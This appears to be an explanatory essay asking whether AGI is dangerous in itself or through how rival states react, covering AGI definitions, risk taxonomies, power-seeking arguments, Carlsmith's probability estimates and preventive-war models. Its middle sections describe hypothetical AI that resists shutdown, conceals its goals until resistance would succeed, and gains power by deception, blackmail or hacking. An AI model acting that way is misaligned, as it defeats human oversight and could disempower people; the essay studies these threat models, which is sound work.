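# Is artificial general intelligence dangerous in itself, or through its destabilising effects?

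## What AGI is, and what "dangerous in itself" would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people do, across many fields and with some autonomy, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Many researchers and officials think such machines could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how. Some worry that the machine itself might pursue aims nobody gave it and overpower the people who tried to stop it. Others worry about how people would react to the machine. For instance, a government might attack a rival because the rival's AI project seems close to success. These two dangers call for different precautions.

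The term "AGI" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, where he used it for systems that match or surpass the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The term suited people who wanted broadly capable machines when much of the field was building programs for single tasks such as chess.

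### Three definitions and one machine

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares machines with humans on paid work, and covers only systems that do that work largely by themselves.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) prefer a scale that grades a system by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A general system is "Emerging" if it matches an unskilled person or does somewhat better, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. To qualify for a level, it must perform at that level on most non-physical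 tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, but they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

RAND, a US policy research organisation, uses a looser description of AGI. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) describes AGI as having "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". This description includes no percentile, list of tasks or mention of autonomy.

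Take GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. On RAND's description it has a good claim to be AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where a player must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. (Its overall score there was 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, so even a single test can give two rather different pictures.)

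By the definition in OpenAI's own charter, AGI has not yet arrived. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the AGI Society lists only 41.4% on another benchmark, AutomationBench. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concluded that the public evidence does not yet show superiority at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's scale cannot settle the question, because Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and declined to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass. The AGI Society notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the AGI era has begun but still calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

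The problem predates Astra. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grouped definitions of AGI into families and checked whether each supports the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychometric tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without data on how far AI replaces workers. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are provisional. Still, it seems right that more results will not settle the matter if people disagree about which results count. *A Definition of AGI*, one of the psychometric proposals, uses the well-educated adult as its standard and gave GPT-5, a 2025 model,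 a score of 57%. Nobody can convert that score into a level on Google DeepMind's scale or a share of the world's jobs.

To make the measurement possible, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose private tests of ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. They would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, probably an easier standard than the skilled adults of the 2023 scale. Some psychologists doubt that there is a general intelligence to measure. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley denies that it exists in machines or in people. Gopnik argues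 that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan badly.

Superintelligence is no easier to define. Morris and colleagues apply the term to a general system that outperforms every human. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a stricter definition from the AI Futures group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, which requires the machine's lead over the best humans to be twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who finds that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. But how general a system is and how capable it is are separate questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely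 articulate. Someone who calls AGI dangerous may therefore be thinking of a much stronger machine than GPT-6 Astra.

How each definition treats autonomy matters most for the question of danger. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability. Higher capability makes a fully autonomous mode of use possible, but designers can still choose to run the system as a tool that acts only when a person calls on it. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. A machine could get the top score on every capability test and remain harmless, or score poorly and still cause damage. Deciding whether a system is AGI therefore doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, which has to be investigated separately.

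### Accidents, misuse and structure

The standard division of harms from AI comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts recognised two kinds, misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses the technology unethically, such as by spreading a fake video to disrupt politics. An accident means that the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third kind, structure, meaning the pressures that a technology creates even for competent, well-meaning people.

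Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies mobilised by rail on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war, even though the railways worked as their builders intended. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on a state's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a first attack. AI that helped one state track another's submarines and missiles could put that ability in doubt, and a frightened government might then escalate first in a crisis. The fighting that followed need not involve any AI system.

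Harm from an accident or misuse can be traced to a single agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, who could have prevented it by behaving better. Structural danger has no such agent, because changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

The labels "accident" and "misuse" don't clearly cover negligence, where a developer does not intend the harm but should have prevented it. Readers of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over such cases. One commenter suggested that they sit between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that people call the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Plainer names avoid some of this confusion: the system's own behaviour, its deliberate misuse, and other people's reactions to it. A negligent release then belongs under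 the system's own behaviour, because these categories sort harm by its source rather than by who is to blame.

### The two-world test

Two thought experiments separate these sources in most cases. The first is set in a calm, cooperative world where states trust one another, companies share what they learn about safety, and nobody wants to use the machine to hurt anyone. The machine is the one that people would really build, with all its flaws. Any danger that remains comes from the machine. A system is "dangerous in itself" if it is likely to cause catastrophe through its own behaviour, even if nobody misuses it and no rival reacts to it.

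We can then imagine a perfectly obedient machine, one that does what its operators intend and stops when they tell it to, in today's tense world of nuclear rivals, criminals and hurried companies. Any danger that remains comes through people. It is misuse if it would disappear without the person or group with bad intentions, and reaction if it would persist because of how everyone else responds.

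In *Our principles*, for example, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, warns of a future in which a handful of companies hold power through their control of superintelligence. The companies would have this power because the system obeys them. Better control of the system would therefore not help, but wider access or democratic oversight might.

However, the test holds the machine fixed, so it cannot reveal why the machine has its flaws. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. The same car would still crash in the calm world. The test would therefore correctly attribute the death to the machine's own behaviour, but it would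 not reveal the commercial pressure behind the engineers' decision.

In its charter, OpenAI expresses the same worry on a larger scale, that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the two problems as interdependent. The paper argues that people need to keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and that they need enough stability among rivals to build the arrangements that would let them keep it. So some dangers lie in the AI system itself but are caused by the rivalry around it.

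### Sorting RAND's five problems

Mitre's testimony draws on a February 2025 RAND paper by Mitre and Joel Predd. The paper lists five problems that AGI poses for national security, which are good cases to try the test on because they differ so much.

| Problem | What Mitre describes | Calm world, real machine | Tense world, obedient machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden, decisive capability, such as a cyber strike that leaves the enemy unable to strike back | Goes: nobody would launch it | Remains |
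| Systemic shifts | States that adopt AGI well gain military and political power over those that do not | Mostly goes: power shifts, but nobody exploits it | Remains |
| Empowered non-experts | A "malicious mentor" guides amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons | Goes: nobody wants the weapon | Remains |
| Artificial entities | An AGI escapes human control, acts against its designers' intentions and resists shutdown | Remains | Goes |
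| Instability | Nations and companies race for AGI and misjudge one another | Goes | Remains |

Only the artificial entity is clearly dangerous in itself. According to the argument from power-seeking, a machine might resist shutdown because avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help it achieve almost any goal. A perfectly obedient machine would not pose this danger, even in a hostile world.

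The danger from non-experts depends largely on whom the system obeys. A system that obeys every user will teach a terrorist too, and is more useful to him than one that disobeys. A system that obeys only its developer can refuse, provided that the developer has told it to and nobody steals it. This danger also does not require full AGI. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites OpenAI's 2024 documentation for its o1 model, in which raters preferred AI-written plans for chemical and biological weapons to experts' plans 72% of the time. Turning a written plan into a weapon is still difficult, as Mitre acknowledges, although advances in related fields are making this easier.

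Instability is the furthest of the five from danger in itself, because it would exist even if every AGI project failed. Mitre expects that governments' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and about what their rivals intend, could matter as much as the technology. Mistaken beliefs, like correct ones, could lead to an arms build-up or a pre-emptive move.

A single entry in the table could outweigh the rest, so the four out of five that concern people's reactions and misuse do not necessarily make up four-fifths of the danger. Mitre was addressing a committee on the armed services, and a list for that audience will naturally distinguish several kinds of rivalry and only one kind of runaway machine. The entries also affect one another. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) records Mitre's warning that progress on one problem can make another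 worse. For example, a government that hurried its own AGI programme for fear of a rival's wonder weapon would add to the instability.

Three positions follow. People who consider AGI dangerous in itself think a machine with general intelligence could pursue its own goals and overpower humanity, even in a peaceful world where everyone meant well. People who put destabilising effects first think the greater danger is AI's effect on rival states, nuclear deterrence, work and political power, which can begin before any AGI exists. A third group thinks the danger depends on a machine's particular abilities and how people use them, not on whether it counts as AGI.

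## The view that AGI is dangerous in itself

People who think AGI is dangerous in itself expect that a capable planner with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, even if it hated no one and nobody had programmed it to fear death or to steal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even systems with harmless goals would do harm unless people designed them carefully. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more games, so any plan that leaves the plug within reach scores badly by the robot's own measure. More computing power would improve its play, so plans that involve breaking into other machines score well.

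Omohundro thought this would hold for neural networks, theorem provers and every other design, as long as the system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He called the resulting tendencies "drives", but defined them as those that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so even in this bold early version of the argument, a designer might be able to prevent them.

Real programs rarely pursue goals so consistently, but Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would come to do so. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and gaining nothing. A self-improving machine would look for flaws like this in itself and remove them, until it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*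 (2021), the most careful later version of the argument, tries to do without this step.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. This removes the comforting thought that a clever enough machine would also be a wise one. It is a claim about what is possible, though, and says little about what engineers are likely to build. (Bostrom did think that a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with humane values, but that was years before language models.)

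According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to pursue these aims. For example, a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it valued.

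Bostrom attached conditions to this thesis. Expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that faces rivals of similar strength or has no easy way to turn raw materials into something useful. The thesis is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious competitor, which would be far more powerful than an AI that matches skilled office workers.

### From planning to disempowerment

The best-known recent statement of the view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people who build a superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the institute's case step by step.

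The argument begins with planning. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, and to do so reliably, a system has to find ways round obstacles that nobody foresaw. MIRI compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics when an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use "wants" to mean that an AI reliably steers towards an outcome, whether or not it feels anything. In another part, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they argue that training for skill produces this persistence automatically, and that persistence helps even when the target is slightly wrong.

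One reader of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a LessWrong post that defends the same link, reasonably objected that a system might be excellent at working out which action would produce the most of something without pursuing that thing itself. It might just apply the same skill to whatever question someone asked next. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and says it would be a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be especially useful. But he expects that they will be, since running a business or a series of experiments seems to require planning.

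The next step in the argument is that an AI may end up with goals nobody intended. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well in training. They do not write in its goals, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Chapter 2*, call such systems "grown, not crafted". Many different goals could produce the same scores. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose well enough until someone invented junk food. A company might choose a bad goal for its AI, but MIRI thinks the more basic problem is that companies cannot yet reliably give an AI any goal they choose.

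If a capable planner has a goal its makers did not intend, power would help it achieve that goal, almost whatever the goal is. Carlsmith thinks this is nearly true by definition. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or seeking, but the hiders learned to seize the ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them. Not every unintended goal leads an AI to seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies one town but not its neighbour. That could do serious harm, but it would not threaten everyone unless the AI also, for example, broke into other computers to improve its calculations or blocked the engineers who came to fix it.

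Such resistance distinguishes the danger from an ordinary malfunction. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. A planner has a reason to prevent people from changing its goal, because nobody would then be working towards the old one. It also has a reason to behave well until resistance would succeed. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would cooperate while cooperation yielded more digits, and turn on people once it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

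Tests may therefore miss the problem. MIRI points out that if you give someone power in a board game while they know you are watching, you learn little about whether they would abuse real power. Punishing the misbehaviour that testers catch might not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that such feedback could reward systems for seeking power discreetly.

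The most serious and most disputed claim is that people would permanently lose power. MIRI imagines a system at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, completing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a system to wipe out humanity, whether to remove a possible rival, to use the matter and energy that people depend on, or as a side effect of building on an enormous scale. In Carlsmith's less dramatic version, many systems that each seek some power could together leave people permanently unable to take it back. This requires neither a sudden leap in ability nor a single dominant machine.

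### Agency matters more than generality

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans for their objectives using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning this model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. An APS system need not be AGI, and Carlsmith doubts that any single threshold marks where the danger starts.

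The danger arises when one system combines broad knowledge of the world with planning for its own objectives. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans well, but it models only the board, so it could never plan to stop someone from switching it off. A text predictor may contain a great deal of knowledge about politics and produce an excellent business plan on request, but it need not be pursuing any objective when it does.

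Generality matters because it tends to combine knowledge of the world with the ability to plan. An AI that learns from much of the internet will pick up how companies, computers and governments work, whether or not its designers want it to. To take over a whole job, it will probably have to plan as well. But Google DeepMind's scale allows for a general system that people use purely as a tool, and such a system might never plan for objectives of its own. A more specialised hacking agent might plan for its own objectives and know enough about the world to be dangerous.

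Splitting the work among narrow programs may not avoid the danger. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with four such programs. One proposes plans, a second predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether human judges would find it legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue profit, although none of them does so alone. People could do some of the work and so keep a check on the rest, but they would slow it down, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to remove them.

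### Carlsmith's arithmetic

In April 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a probability for each step of the argument, assuming that the earlier steps had come true. The probabilities all cover the period up to 2070. The last column of the table shows, for each premise, what the overall probability would be if that premise were certain.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Total if certain |
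|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
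| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, to about 2.6%. Only the two 40% figures can double without passing 100%. Doubling either brings the total to 10.3%, and doubling both brings it to about 21%. The result therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to build systems that are both safe and useful, and on whether people could contain the damage once it had begun.

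In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised the estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises. Doubling either of the 40% figures would produce that change. Treating the first two premises as certain would raise the estimate almost as much, since the other four multiply to 9.9%. Anyone who believes that companies can already build APS systems and are keen to do so would therefore start from an estimate of about 10%, even if they share Carlsmith's original doubts about the other four premises.

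MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For the probabilities of six premises to multiply to 90%, they would have to average about 98%. The institute must therefore regard nearly every step as close to certain, or think that catastrophe could arrive by many other routes. In *More Was Possible*, the critic Clara Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. This fault is more serious in an argument that extinction is nearly certain than in an argument that it has a 5% chance.

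Some people distrust the method of multiplying the probabilities of premises. Forecasters are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the overall estimate. For example, ten steps at 90% each give 35%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, safety has evidently proved difficult, and the chance of something worse is higher than it would seem from today. And a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

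Carlsmith accepts these points. He treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the scenarios it leaves out. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is not an independent check, because he chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version. He defends the method by arguing that a single overall guess also depends on several things going wrong, but without listing them. That seems right, but the total is still imprecise. When he used low and high guesses for each premise, he got anything from about 1% to about 40%. The separate figures are probably more useful than their product, because two people can use them to find out which step they disagree about.

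### Does having a goal lead to seeking power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with most goals but denies that most agents would therefore pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He gives the example that money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise have several goals, some of which rule out harming people. The argument for danger holds only if an agent cares so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity being disempowered in order to gain power.

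Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines the best-known result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define an agent's power in a state *s* as:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and V\* is the total reward from the best course of action from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Roughly, an agent is powerful if it could do well from its present state whatever its goal. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options give at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the rewards, and that actions which keep options open tend to be best.

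As a simple example of the counting, suppose an agent must end up either switched off or in one of two rooms, and we assign three different values to these outcomes at random. "Off" gets the highest value in a third of cases, so two-thirds of possible goals favour staying on. With 99 rooms, the share of goals that favour staying on rises to 99%.

Thorstad replies by replacing "off" with a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers eight different pastimes and there are still two rooms, then by the same counting, 80% of possible goals favour Dreamland. If we accept that result, engineers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. We could reject it because any intelligent agent would see that the eight pastimes are much the same, but then counting outcomes was never a good guide to behaviour. Training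 also doesn't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but this doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her.

Two writers defend part of the argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, since one option might bring more money and another more information. But he finds the argument more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controlled everything could bring about whichever outcome best suited its goals. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People may hold back partly because power is hard to get. On both accounts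 the danger grows as the AI becomes more capable, so the argument is more convincing for superintelligence than for an AI that only matches skilled professionals.

Thorstad also doubts that training would produce goals as bad as the argument requires. The AI researcher Stuart Russell once imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gave everyone alive tumours so that it could test treatments on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it on moral grounds. MIRI would not find this reassuring, because an AI can pass an ethics test without sharing the values it tests for. One conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power, but it counts against stories in which the machine causes a disaster by taking an instruction too literally. The remaining worry is about a machine that understands what people meant and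 pursues something else.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends instrumental convergence against related criticism from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That is a fair description of the theory, and in 2023 there was little other evidence. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) interviewed six researchers who worked on the risk, and several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern. Hadshar judged the case "concerning but inconclusive". Nobody can work out the size of the incentive from first principles, but the behaviour of more recent systems offers some evidence about it.

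### Would a conflict pay, and could the machine win it?

Even a machine with bad goals might do better by trading with people than by fighting them. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that a more productive party can gain from trade with a less productive one. Suppose an AI were a thousand times better than people at research but only twice as good at mending pipes. It would gain by leaving the pipes to people and spending its time on research.

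The usual answer is that Ricardo compared trade only with being left alone, not with robbery. A commenter in *Comparative advantage and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that the theorem leaves open whether one side could do even better by killing the other and taking its property. MIRI's example is that once people had cars, they didn't keep trading with horses but turned the surplus animals into glue. If an AI could replace human workers with copies of itself, the workers' labour might be worth less than the land and energy they need.

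The reply works only if the AI can win with few losses and then manage alone. While people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy its own supplies. Fighting would also be risky if other AI systems of similar strength might join in, one of the complications Bostrom admitted he could not resolve. MIRI expects a superintelligence to wait until it could strike decisively. That is plausible for a machine far stronger than everyone else, but before then there could be a long period in which cooperation would serve the AI better.

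Another objection is that intelligence alone can't act on the physical world. Carlsmith notes that a lone human without education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power came from tools, culture and large numbers of people working together. Experiments also take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI concedes this, noting that a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't let you shop a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time you spend in the store. But it argues that a fast thinker would learn to need fewer tests, much as the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because they can't afford many launches.

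Carlsmith's more down-to-earth answer is that an AI could gain physical power by paying, deceiving or blackmailing people, hacking into automated factories, or selling useful services and investing the money. None of these is certain to work. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide, and people who noticed the first thefts would start to defend themselves. This is largely why Carlsmith put only 40% on the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. How far an AI could get would depend on how much of the economy already ran without people. As MIRI says, a company could keep a superintelligence safe by burying it underground with no network connection, but then it would be useless. Much of an AI's physical power would come from people who gave it access because they wanted the work done.

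### How much depends on the way people build it

Only one step in the argument, the usefulness of power, applies to any AGI that plans for objectives, whatever its design. An AGI that only answered questions might fall outside the argument. The other steps depend on engineering and circumstances more than the phrase "dangerous in itself" tends to suggest.

The clearest case is the worry about unintended goals, which rests on today's training methods. These methods shape what a system does, but they don't let anyone choose or inspect its goals. MIRI itself expects that AI could in principle be built without these defects, though it thinks finding out how could take generations.

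Resistance to correction also depends on design. Carlsmith describes systems that would shut themselves down, or ask people for guidance, when they met a situation their designers had not planned for. Training might also teach a system never to consider plans that involve seizing power. He calls this "a delicate dance", since the system would have to understand power well enough to be useful but consistently ignore what it could do with it. Whether resistance would disempower people depends on how strong the machine is compared with everyone else, and on what people have connected it to.

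The phrase "dangerous in itself" is still apt, because the danger in this argument doesn't depend on malicious actors or competition. MIRI (2025) considers a world almost exactly like the calm one in the two-world test. A single international project does all frontier AI development under tight controls, and every other country and company has stopped. MIRI concludes that, even then, by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

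Carlsmith's estimate would hold up less well. He gives 65% to his fourth premise, that deployed systems will do a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expects less responsible developers to take risks and others to follow so as not to fall behind. In a calmer world, both that figure and his total would be lower. "In itself" fairly describes where the harm comes from in both arguments, but it is misleading if it suggests that every possible AGI would be dangerous. The narrower claim with the best support is that a very capable planner would be dangerous even among careful and friendly people if they had built it with methods that cannot reliably set or check its goals.

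## The view that the danger lies in how rival states react

An AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still lead to war, because other governments would face the consequences of whatever its owners asked it to do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make conflict between great powers more likely. They think a highly capable AI would threaten rival states even if its makers fully controlled it, so those states might sabotage the project rather than wait for it to succeed.

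This argument requires only that a government expects to become much weaker than a rival and thinks it can still do something about it, whatever the machine's goals are. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND lists hypothetical capabilities that might frighten a government this much. Advocates of AGI have suggested that it could provide weapons and cyberattacks that other states can't defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and propaganda tools that could reshape another country's politics.

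A government fights a preventive war when it attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive war when it attacks because it thinks an enemy is about to strike. Mueller notes that pre-emption may be legal, while a merely preventive war usually is not.

### Why a promise would not be enough

Wars are expensive, so it is not obvious why a government that fears decline would fight rather than negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon took up this puzzle in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". Suppose two states want a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of conquering it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect a war to leave it with 40 on average, so both would do better under any split that gives each more than 40. If they fight anyway, something must be stopping them from finding such a deal or from trusting it.

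One of Fearon's explanations for war is that states hide their strength and bluff about it, so they disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. A deal that suits both sides today has to hold after their relative strength changes. A state that was about to get AGI could offer its rival generous terms and promise, perhaps sincerely, to keep to them afterwards. But once it had AGI it could demand more, and no court or police force could hold a great power to its word. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has a fair chance of winning.

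Building a machine that obeys its government doesn't solve the problem, since it would also obey the next president or general secretary. Inspections might help, as they have with nuclear weapons, but they would be hard to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. Inspectors would have to look so closely that they might learn the other side's military and industrial secrets. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to rapid progress in AI, adds that national pride could get in the way, because leaders may refuse to give up any of their country's autonomy even when the necessary coordination depends on it.

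### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly a government would have to believe in the shift before an attack seemed worthwhile.

Suppose two states are in dispute over a prize worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. Each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so holding the whole prize for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would settle the matter permanently. If the first state attacks now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning, and the war costs it 0.1 of the prize in every period. Attacking is therefore worth:

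(0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 4

If the state waits, the best it can hope for in this period is that its rival buys peace by handing over the whole prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rival will concede only as much as the state could get by fighting. That is still worth 4 if nothing has changed. If the rival has AGI, however, the state's chance of winning falls to 0.2, and fighting is worth only (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 1. Let *q* be the probability that the state gives to this shift. Waiting is then worth at most:

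1 + 0.9 × [4(1 − *q*) + 1*q*] = 4.6 − 2.7*q*

Attacking is better once *q* passes about 22%, so the state might attack even if it thinks its rival's project is far more likely to fail than to succeed.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Change to the example | Belief at which attack pays |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| War costs 0.3 of the prize per period (and no bargain is worth less than zero) | 44% |
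| Later bargains share the savings from peace equally | 56% |
| The chance of winning falls to 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 67% |
| The chance of winning falls to 0.2 in six equal steps, one per period | Never |
| War costs 0.4 or more (and no bargain is worth less than zero) | Never |

In the fifth row, perhaps the most surprising, the state loses just as much strength in the end, and may be certain that it will, but it never does better by attacking. The rival can make up for each small loss in a gradual decline with a concession in the same period, but even the whole prize is too little to make up for a sudden decline. So a fast change is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

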